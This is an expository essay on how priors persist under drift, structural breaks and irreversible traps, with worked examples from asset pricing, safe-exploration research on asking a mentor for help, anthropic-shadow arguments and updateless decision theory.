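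This only works if the agent allows for drift. A pollster who was certain that support never changes would weight all the polls equally. After 1,000 days they would report a standard deviation of 0.03 points, but the real errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, nearly 60 times as large. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, warn that ordinary Bayesian updating adapts slowly in a changing environment and can leave the agent confident in a wrong value. They add that simply forgetting old data is also a weak solution, because old conditions often return. A toy shop that discarded last December's sales data would order too little stock this December. Their method lets the agent choose which past observations to use.

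People may also forget old evidence when the environment is stable. *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory* (Nagel and Xu, 2019) starts from evidence that people's expectations about the economy depend on what they have lived through. In its model, the true growth process is stable, but after each new growth figure the investor moves their estimate a fixed share of the way toward it. Nagel and Xu call this perpetual learning, and it caps the effective sample size in the same way that real drift would.

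### Sudden breaks

Some changes are abrupt. A party's support might stay level for months and then jump when it replaces its leader. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method for such data. The method divides the data into regimes and tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break. The agent doesn't know the run length, so for each possible value it keeps a probability and an estimate based only on the data since the corresponding break.

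When a new observation arrives, the agent multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the observation given that run length. It then accounts for the possibility of another break. With a constant hazard of 1/100, each run has a 1% chance of ending at every step and otherwise grows by one, so regimes last 100 steps on average. Finally, the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It forecasts by averaging over all the run lengths.

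Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a break are independent. Gundersen (2019) explains in a guide to the method that each regime's parameters are a fresh draw from one fixed prior. The agent therefore ignores data from before a break and starts again from that prior. One algorithm in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (2024) explicitly decides whether to restart from the default prior by comparing how well that prior and the agent's current beliefs predicted the latest observation.

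Suppose a party's support has stayed at 50% for so long that pollsters are practically certain of that level. Today's poll, with the usual standard deviation of 1 point, puts it at 46%. Three pollsters agree about everything up to yesterday but disagree about breaks in the level. All three centre their predictions for any new level on 50%.

| Average time between breaks | Standard deviation of new levels | Probability of a break, given today's poll |
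|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 5 points | 81% |
| 1,000 days | 5 points | 30% |
| 100 days | 1 point | 28% |

If tomorrow's poll also comes in at 46%, all three will be more than 99% sure that a break has happened. Their different priors about change hardly matter to someone who can wait a day, but they could change the decision of a campaign manager who has to buy advertising tonight.

An agent who doesn't expect breaks does much worse. *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (2026) studies investors who assume the market is stable. Their errors jump near a break, more so when the shift is larger.

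### Which beliefs persist

In well-behaved models like these, an agent soon forgets its starting belief about the current state, but it can keep its starting beliefs about how and how often the environment changes and what unseen regimes would be like. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) lists what a designer has to specify for this kind of learning, including a model of the measurements, a process that describes the change (such as the time since the last break), and a prior over the parameters given that process. These choices can combine slow drift with abrupt resets, but they don't come from the data.

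Data can still correct some beliefs about change. A pollster who doesn't know q can estimate it from how the polls move, as long as the drift itself is stable. This is slow, because most of the movement between one poll and the next is noise. If the pollster knows r, 1,000 daily polls provide about as much information about q as seeing 25 nightly steps directly, which is enough to place q between roughly 0.006 and 0.017 with 95% confidence. The prior on q therefore also washes out, but about forty times more slowly than if the steps were visible.

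Learning is slower still when breaks are rare. If breaks come every 100 days, ten years of daily polls cover about 36 regimes. If they come every few years, the same 3,650 polls may cover only three. Each regime counts as a single case, like a shop in the two-level model. With three cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for the spread between regimes is twelve times the lower end. The effective sample size for predicting where support will settle after the next break is about three, however precisely the polls measured each level. The same limit applies to predicting the next generation of AI systems from data on several earlier ones.

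A decision can therefore be prior-bound even though the agent tracks the present almost perfectly. This happens when the outcome depends on a regime that hasn't occurred, or on the chance of entering one. A utility company may know today's electricity demand to within a fraction of a percent and still have little besides its prior for predicting demand in a war.

Even the break models assume that change follows a fixed rule, with a constant hazard and a single prior over regimes. The agent could allow the hazard to change, but would then need a prior about how hazards change and would have even fewer cases from which to correct it. *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) drops the fixed rule in a model of the stock market. The process behind dividends changes in ways that nobody can foresee, and investors use a set of priors instead of one. This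 may be more realistic for some kinds of change, but it leaves investors without a single probability to update.

### Weitzman's asset-pricing model

In Weitzman's 2007 article on asset prices, beliefs about unseen conditions dominate the answer. The article concerns the equity premium, the extra return investors get from shares over safe assets. *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"* (Weitzman, 2005) sets out the problem in a simpler two-period model. Over about a century, American shares returned around 7% a year and safe short-term bills around 1%, a premium of roughly 6 percentage points. Annual growth in consumption per person averaged about 2%, with a standard deviation of 2%.

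In the standard theory, the premium equals investors' risk aversion multiplied by the variance of consumption growth. Economists usually put risk aversion between 1 and 3. A value of 2 gives a premium of 2 × 0.0004, or 0.08%, but the actual premium is 75 times as large. Explaining it by risk aversion alone would require a value of 150.

Weitzman argues that the standard calculation treats the variance of past growth as the true variance. An investor who doesn't know the true variance, V, should average over its possible values. With risk aversion at 2, the premium becomes the logarithm of the expected value of e^(2V). Very large values of V contribute to this average far out of proportion to their probabilities. If growth usually has a standard deviation of 2%, but each year has a small chance of being extreme, each row of the table would produce a premium of about 6%.

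| Standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption in an extreme year | Chance of an extreme year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion |

Investors can learn far more from the past if the variance is fixed than if it can change. If it is fixed, a century of growth with a standard deviation of 2% multiplies the odds against a standard deviation of 1 by about 10¹⁴⁸. If each year might be an extreme one, a century of ordinary years lowers the odds that the annual chance is 1 in 100, rather than zero, by a factor of only 2.7. It barely changes the odds for the other two rows.

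In Weitzman's 2007 model, the hidden parameters keep drifting, so the investor's information about them goes out of date. The predictive distribution for growth never loses its fat tail, and Weitzman concludes that asset prices remain very sensitive to prior beliefs even with unlimited data. The same mechanism drives the dismal theorem, but drift makes it stronger. If drift capped the effective sample size at 20 in the climate example, the dangerous region would stop retreating at 1/22,000 of today's consumption.

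In the 2005 version, a single number in the prior controls how much uncertainty remains. As that number approaches zero, the predicted premium and the volatility of shares rise without limit, and the safe interest rate falls without limit. One value comes close to matching all three observed figures. Weitzman therefore treats market prices as evidence of what investors must believe about the unseen risks. Matching three facts with one number is some evidence for the theory. But the theory could have accommodated almost any premium, and consumption data can't show whether investors hold the required belief.

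In *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010) tested the idea by giving investors realistic priors about the volatility of consumption growth, chosen so that expected utility and asset prices stay finite. They found that matching the historical premium and safe rate would require implausibly high uncertainty. The table above gives a sense of why. In a year when the standard deviation is 1, consumption would have about a one-in-six chance of falling by more than 60%. By comparison, American consumption fell by about 4.6% a year during the Great Depression.

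They also report that the implausible priors and the realistic ones imply almost identical probabilities of a consumption disaster but opposite asset prices. This counts against Weitzman's explanation of the stock market, because investors probably don't hold the implausible priors. It also supports the more general claim about sensitivity, because two people could agree almost exactly on the probability of every measurable disaster and still disagree completely about what a share is worth.

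### Learning about depressions

A prior can have large and lasting effects without such extreme possibilities. *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium* (Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer, 2016) models investors who dislike uncertainty about the distant future and want it resolved early. They expect any revision to their estimate of long-run growth to be permanent, because they would already have made any further change they could predict. A small revision can therefore greatly change the value they put on the whole future.

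In the main example, the economy switches between a normal state and a depression modelled on the 1930s. Each quarter, a normal economy has a 1-in-384 chance of entering a depression, and a depression has a 1-in-16 chance of ending. On average, this gives one four-year depression per century. Investors know which state the economy is in but don't know these two probabilities. Their priors are centred on the true values, so the investors are not unduly pessimistic. The priors are as precise as 100, 200 or 300 years of earlier data would make them.

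| What investors start with | Average equity premium |
|---|---|
| 100 years of data, with one depression | 5.6% |
| 200 years, with two depressions | 4.8% |
| 300 years, with three depressions | 4.3% |
| The true probabilities | 0.9% |

Even after three centuries, uncertainty about the two probabilities makes the premium nearly five times what it would be if investors knew them. The simulated results are averages over 20,000 histories, with risk aversion set at 4. The premium in American data from 1929 to 2011 was 5.0%.

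Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also calculated the share of wealth that investors would give up to avoid one period of uncertainty about each parameter, if they would learn its true value afterward anyway. For the chance that a depression continues, investors would give up 54% with 100 years of data and 35% with 300. For the average growth rate during a depression, they would give up 8.1% and 2.6%, and for the variances, close to zero. Investors get 16 quarterly observations of growth from a typical depression, but they see it end only once. With 200 years of data, living through one twelve-year depression would raise their estimate of how long depressions last from four years to nearly seven.

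The size of these effects and how long the prior matters depend partly on the investors' preferences. In a simpler version, where investors are unsure only about average growth, the reward for bearing risk is still 37% higher after a century of data than if they knew the average. If investors with the same beliefs don't care when uncertainty is resolved, the effect almost disappears within ten years.

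Collin-Dufresne and colleagues (2012) also considered structural breaks in an earlier draft of the paper. Each quarter, the economy had a small probability of getting a new average growth rate, drawn from a given distribution. Investors had to start learning again after each break, so the uncertainty never went away, and the premium and the volatility of returns were again much higher than if investors had known the growth rate.

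In another example from the published paper, investors are unsure whether average growth drifts. In one model, growth varies randomly around a fixed average. In the other, the average itself moves slowly, by amounts too small to detect easily. The equity premium would be 0.7% if investors knew that the average was fixed and 5.0% if they knew that it moved. When they give the second model a probability of only 4%, the premium is 4.3%, because they would be much worse off if that model were true.

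That probability has to fall below 0.01% before it stops mattering. Investors who began with even odds would need, on average, about 800 years of data to reach that level, even if average growth really was fixed. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues applied the calculation to actual American consumption from 1947 to 2010. Investors who began with a 9% probability that average growth drifts would have ended at about 50%, less certain than when they started.

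## Catastrophes that end learning

Investors who need 800 years of data to settle a question keep receiving data whatever they do in the meantime, but other agents can make mistakes that stop them from learning anything more. A trap is an action or state from which the agent cannot recover. A climber killed when a rotten rope breaks, for example, cannot use that evidence to choose a better rope. Traps make some experiments too dangerous to run. Some researchers also think that traps distort the historical record, because only survivors can examine it.

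### A minimal trap

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Nobody has tried the other, and choosing it is irreversible. With probability p, it gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0 at every step. We can measure the agent's shortfall against someone who knew from the start whether the untried action would give 1 or 0.

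Suppose the agent plays safe for a fraction x of all the steps and then switches. If the untried action is good, the agent loses 0.5 for every step it waited, an average of 0.5x. If it is bad, the agent loses 0.5 for every step after the switch, an average of 0.5(1 − x). Weighting these losses by their probabilities gives:

expected average shortfall = 0.5 × [px + (1 − p)(1 − x)]

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The best strategy is to switch at once if p is above one half and never to switch if it is below. Randomizing the time of the switch doesn't help, because it only averages the results of switching at different times. If p is 0.4, the best strategy has an expected average shortfall of 0.2, whether the agent acts for ten steps or ten billion.

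If the agent could go back after one step, it would try the new action once and lose 0.5 if the action was bad. Its total expected loss would be 0.3. Over a thousand steps that averages 0.0003 a step, and the average keeps shrinking as the number of steps grows.

The safe action gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so its results have a likelihood ratio of 1 and p never changes. An agent who starts with p at 0.49 will refuse the new action forever, while one who starts at 0.51 will take it immediately. Both choices are prior-bound, and the second agent will learn which hypothesis is true only when it is too late to use that knowledge.

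### Learning about traps safely

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has generalized this point, observing that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable. In Kosoy's setting, a discount factor gives each reward slightly less weight than the one before. As this factor approaches 1, the agent cares about an ever longer future. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's expected shortfall, averaged over the prior, goes to zero in this limit. In the minimal trap, the shortfall stays at 0.5 times the smaller of p and 1 − p however patient the agent is.

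An agent can still try to maximize expected utility under its prior, a goal that remains well defined when there are traps. But finding the policy that does this is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

Some priors that contain traps are learnable because the agent can gather evidence about a dangerous action without taking it. Suppose each safe step in the minimal trap also produces a signal about the untried action that is right 60% of the time. An agent who starts at even odds typically needs about 85 steps to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. Waiting that long forgoes at most about 43 units of reward, a trivial amount over a million steps. An agent with a longer future can wait for stronger evidence, so its average shortfall goes to zero as the horizon grows.

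Kosoy suggests a procedure for finding such cases. The agent starts by taking only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it considers, and updates on the results. Once it has ruled out some hypotheses, more actions may be safe under all that remain, so it adds them and continues. Someone crossing a frozen lake can do much the same by testing the ice from the shore, walking out as far as it is thick enough, and testing again. The procedure succeeds if the agent eventually finds enough safe actions to act well. Checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard, but Kosoy argues that checking whether this procedure will work is much easier.

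Many learning algorithms are optimistic about whatever they haven't tried, because disappointing results will correct the optimism. Kosoy would keep the optimism for questions that can be settled with little harm and replace it with pessimism where finding out could do great harm. This seems sensible, but the agent's prior determines which hypotheses it considers and which actions are safe under each one. If the agent never considered that a warm spring might thin the ice from below, the procedure could lead it onto the thin ice.

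### A fear the agent never tests

An agent can also get stuck if it wrongly believes there is a trap. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of universal intelligence. AIXI's prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language, so different languages give different priors.

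If an agent just predicts a sequence that a program can generate, changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that there is no such guarantee when the agent has to act.

The proof starts with any ordinary prior of this type and any computable policy, such as never leaving a certain room. It then adds a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from the policy, the reward, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0 forever. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/(1 + ε), or about 99% and 1% if ε is 0.01.

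As long as the agent stays in the room, both hypotheses give its observations the same probability, so it remains 99% sure of hell. If it left, its expected reward would be at most 0.0099, because leaving has only a 1% chance of bringing any reward. So it will stay as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from staying. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

This agent's prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment, including those where leaving the room is harmless. AIXI does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, much as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would suggest, but it need not learn what would happen if it acted differently. With a suitable prior, its performance can be arbitrarily close to that of any computable policy, good or bad, in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some examples.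 On a row of slot machines, the agent can stay forever with any machine that pays something on average. When predicting binary digits, it can be right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Nobody is likely to choose such an extreme prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter describe the bad choices of language as "unlucky or adversarial". But an agent can get stuck without being 99% sure of hell. In the minimal trap, an agent with p at 0.49 never tests its fear either. The theorem shows that updating correctly isn't enough to prevent this, even from a prior that rules nothing out. We would need some other reason to prefer one prior to another, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a natural choice of language that would decide between them.

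The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The agent in the room would draw the ordinary prior about once in a hundred draws. It would then probably leave and find that nothing terrible happened. But this method corrects an unfounded fear by having the agent do what it fears, so if hell were real, the agent would eventually end up there.

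### Asking someone who knows

Another way to learn about a trap is to ask someone who already knows where it is. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can do this. At each step the agent sees a situation, such as a patient's test results. It can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

The payoff of an action is the probability that it will not cause a catastrophe. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its payoffs, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

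The agent also needs to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action from one situation in another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two. For example, a dose that is right for one patient is nearly right for a very similar patient.

Even with this assumption, the agent may have to keep asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks goes to zero as the number of steps T grows, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means that in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

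Suppose, for example, that a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, there are two actions, and L is 1. An adversary divides the range into 10,000 equal sections and flips a coin in each to decide which action is safe. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Because it is harmless at the edges, the safe action can differ between neighbouring sections without violating local generalization.

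The agent now meets a million situations, spread evenly over the range, and asks for help 1,000 times. The answers cover at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 situations and is wrong in about half of them. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 mistakes the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000. The agent keeps making these mistakes because it has no way of discovering them.

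The adversary succeeds because the agent learns nothing about the next section from advice about the current one. The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a reasonably simple class. Learning theorists often measure a class's simplicity by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. With two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class allow every possible combination of actions. Policies of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff would tell a surgeon to operate on the smaller of two tumours and leave the larger. In the adversary's example, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as T grows.

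Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help can both go to zero as T grows. The proof assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, that this class has a finite VC dimension, and that the situations are not too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the proof instead needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition. Tumour cutoffs do not meet it, because an adversary can keep presenting sizes between the largest tumour the mentor is known to leave and the smallest the mentor is known to operate on.

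The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It then picks a policy at random according to these weights, and that policy proposes an action. If the mentor hasn't taken the same action in a similar enough situation, the algorithm asks for help before acting, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

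### Earning rewards among traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not achieve much else. Plaut and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high rewards when actions can be irreversible and it has only one attempt and less and less help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, under similar assumptions.

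Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so everything the agent loses by entering a trap counts against it. This is stricter than many earlier guarantees, which only require that an agent eventually act as well as possible in whatever situation it has reached. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets that weaker standard, because no action there is better than any other. Thompson sampling can meet such a standard and still enter every trap.

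Research on safe exploration, which studies how agents can learn without causing disasters, usually relies on strong assumptions. Some methods reset the agent after every attempt or assume that it can recover from any error. Others tell the agent in advance which actions are dangerous, or give it a policy that is already safe. Plaut and colleagues use a "Heaven or Hell" problem, essentially the minimal trap, to argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their own method assumes that the agent has access to the mentor.

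The main step in their proof connects reward with safety. The agent can earn less reward than the mentor by choosing worse actions in a given situation or by ending up in worse situations. If the agent's actions lead to nearly the same situations as the mentor's would, neither loss can grow very large. They show that the total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe-avoidance problem. Since that regret goes to zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

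In 2019, Kosoy and, separately, Maillard and colleagues proved related results for worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state. Kosoy's agent could outperform its mentor, provided the mentor took only safe actions and had some chance of taking the best action. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

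The guarantee improves very slowly when it takes many quantities to describe a situation. With n quantities, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). The table gives the value of this expression, which omits constants and logarithms.

| Quantities describing a situation (n) | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
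| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With a hundred quantities, an agent could therefore ask for help almost constantly for a trillion steps without contradicting the theorem. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an accurate measure of how similar two situations are, and recognizing unfamiliar situations is still an open problem in machine learning. They suggest that initial data from elsewhere could greatly reduce the number of questions.

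The mentor must also know what is safe. A human surgeon can warn an AI surgeon about a dangerous incision because many surgeons have seen what happens after one. Their experience can give the agent a large effective sample size for an action it has never tried. If a trap is new to everyone, the mentor's advice rests on the mentor's own prior, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor. People who argue that humanity may get only one critical try with very advanced AI have this situation in mind.

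### What survivors find in their records

Survivors face a related difficulty when they look back at their own history. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) considers a single possible past catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. Let P be the probability that it happened, and Q the probability that, if it did, it would have left no observers.

Imagine 1,000 planets on which P is 0.5 and Q is 0.9. On 500 of them there is no eruption. The other 500 have one, and observers survive on only 50. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and on 50 of these, or about 9%, they find an eruption in their record. The general formula is:

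chance that survivors find the catastrophe = P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ)

In this example, the true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times the share of inhabited planets that have one in their record. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches 1. If a catastrophe left no survivors, no observer would find one in their past, however common it was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people who rely on historical frequencies systematically underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them. They thought that history could not support any confident estimate of the probability of an event that would certainly kill everyone. If so, survivors would be equally likely to see a record without such an event whatever its true rate, and the record would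 never change their prior.

### Survival as evidence

The formula correctly describes what survivors will find when P is known, but people who study past catastrophes are trying to infer P from the record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to this inference, because survival is evidence that the rate of catastrophes is low.

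Suppose life on a planet has lasted eleven periods of a million years each, and its inhabitants find one giant eruption in the record. They know each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to compare a high rate, a 1-in-2 chance of an eruption in each period, with a low rate, a 1-in-11 chance.

| | High rate | Low rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
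| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

The middle row shows the effect that worried Ćirković. Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is evidence for the high rate. But survival is much stronger evidence for the low rate, because life would probably not have lasted so long at the high rate. Together they give a ratio of 72 to 1 in favor of the low rate, exactly the ratio for someone who tossed a coin eleven times and saw one head. According to Thomas, people who find a shadow in the record have considered the middle row and left out the top one.

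Thomas supports this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who watches Earth's history safely from Mars. Jill could have lived to see a fatal eruption, but Jack could not. Both know how long life on Earth has lasted and how many eruptions there were, and Jill can clearly treat that record like a series of coin tosses. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill because they have the same evidence, and it doesn't matter what other evidence each could have had.

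The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a similar argument with two guns. One fires on 999 of every 1,000 trigger pulls and the other on only 1. A player picks a gun at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. Surviving is evidence that the player has the safer gun, and so a reason to keep it for a second round. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch.

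Selection can still make a record misleading. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not it was. If the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence.

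Defenders of the anthropic shadow must explain why our record is like the centenarians'. One reader of *Against Anthropic Shadow* argued that we could only have observed a history with survivors, so we should treat survival as given and use only the evidence in the middle row, but later withdrew the argument. *Against Anthropic Shadow* identifies two assumptions that together would justify treating survival as given. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some would have survivors at any plausible rate of catastrophe. The second is that we should reason as if we were chosen at random from observers at the same point in their planet's history as we are.

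The essay objects that the choice of this group is arbitrary, and that it isn't clear what "the same point" means on another planet. If we count ourselves among all the observers who ever live, the shadow disappears, but the doomsday argument gives a different reason for pessimism. According to this argument, which many philosophers reject, a long future would contain so many observers that we should be surprised to find ourselves near the beginning. The shadow also disappears under the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

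Some conclusions from our place in history depend less on the choice of group. We appeared close to the end of the period in which Earth can support life, which is weak evidence that life rarely develops intelligence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) suggests that this conclusion may hold whether we define intelligence narrowly or broadly. But the argument is about how quickly intelligence evolves, so it doesn't help defend the anthropic shadow.

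Thomas also recalculates two published estimates. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date of Earth's formation to get a limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that survival could not bias. If disasters were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. By Thomas's account, they concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas thinks they could have used the absence of any disaster in 13.7 billion years instead, which gives a stronger limit of about once in 4.5 billion years.

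The other estimate, by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall in 2019, concerns natural risks to our own species. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that humans may have needed much of that time to become capable of studying their past, so that any observers would find a long history behind them. They corrected for this, and in the most extreme version of the correction, the 200,000 years would be no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that if observers take that long to develop, our existence shows that humanity survived the whole period, which is evidence of a low risk. A calculation that includes all the evidence gives the same answer as before the correction.

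Thomas's argument seems right for anyone studying their own history with no special reason to treat survival as given. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers still disagree about how to count one's own existence as evidence, and some researchers continue to defend the shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would still leave at least millions of years. Turchin is more worried that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, for example by starting runaway global warming.

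Even when survivorship does not bias the record, a history without catastrophe provides only limited reassurance. By the rule of three, 200,000 years without human extinction puts the annual risk from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence. That limit covers only hazards present throughout the period.

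## Updating and updateless agents compared

An updateless agent settles its whole policy before any evidence arrives, but that policy can include instructions for responding to evidence. In most decisions, it therefore acts as an updating agent would, even when evidence is plentiful. When evidence is scarce, an updating agent may have to act on little more than its prior even if it updates correctly, but this scarcity is not why the two usually act alike.

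### How a fixed policy can learn

Suppose a company keeps $100 million of stock in a warehouse below an old dam and thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam will burst this spring. Moving the stock would cost $12 million, so it is worth doing if the probability of a burst is above 12%. An inspector will soon deliver a report that is either alarming or reassuring. It has a 60% chance of being alarming if the dam is going to burst and a 40% chance if it isn't.

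If the company is an updating agent, it waits for the report and applies Bayes' rule. An alarming report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability to 14.3%, so the company moves the stock. A reassuring report has a ratio of 1/1.5 and lowers the probability to 6.9%, so the company leaves the stock where it is.

If the company is an updateless agent, it compares whole policies before the report arrives.

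| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never move the stock | $10.0 million |
| Always move it | $12.0 million |
| Move it only after an alarming report | $9.0 million |
| Move it only after a reassuring report | $13.0 million |

The cheapest policy is to move the stock only after an alarming report, which is exactly what the updating company does.

McAllister (2011) describes the general procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the matching output without having to calculate any more expected utilities. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that "updateless" means the agent picks its policy before it updates on what it observes.

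A short derivation shows why the two companies agree. For a policy π, with hypotheses h and possible observations x:

expected utility of π = Σₓ Σₕ P(h) × P(x|h) × U(π(x), h)

Here P(h) is the prior, P(x|h) is the probability of observing x if h is true, and U(π(x), h) is the utility, if h is true, of the act that the policy pairs with x. Each observation's part of the sum depends only on the act paired with that observation, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. By Bayes' rule, P(h) × P(x|h) equals P(x) × P(h|x), the probability of the observation times the posterior. P(x) is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so the best act is the one with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

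This result holds for any prior and for evidence of any strength. It also holds when early acts affect what the agent later observes, as long as the updating agent accounts for its own later choices when it plans.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), which first set out what became updateless decision theory, gives an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out, and never applies Bayes' rule. Its predictions are still the same as an updating agent's. Both always predict the share of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the prediction falls from 1/2 to 4/9.

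Philosophers have reached a similar theory independently. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) proposes a "cohesive" decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do, given its initial probabilities. The agent needs neither willpower nor an earlier promise. Meacham points out that it still uses what it has learned, because the strategies it compares can prescribe different acts for different current beliefs.

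### Counterfactual mugging

The derivation assumes that what happens after one observation doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case that violates this assumption. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement from Omega, after the coin has landed tails.

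The updating agent now gives heads a probability of zero, so paying would only lose it $100, and it refuses. The updateless agent chooses the policy that was best by its prior. Under that prior, paying after tails loses $100 with probability one half and brings in $10,000 with probability one half, for an expected gain of $4,950, so it pays. Both agents know that the coin landed tails, but the updateless agent still gives weight to heads, which the evidence has ruled out.

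With these sums, paying is the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. Similar problems can arise without an unusual predictor. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows her card. The updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, losing 25 cents, to reduce her loss when she draws a high one.

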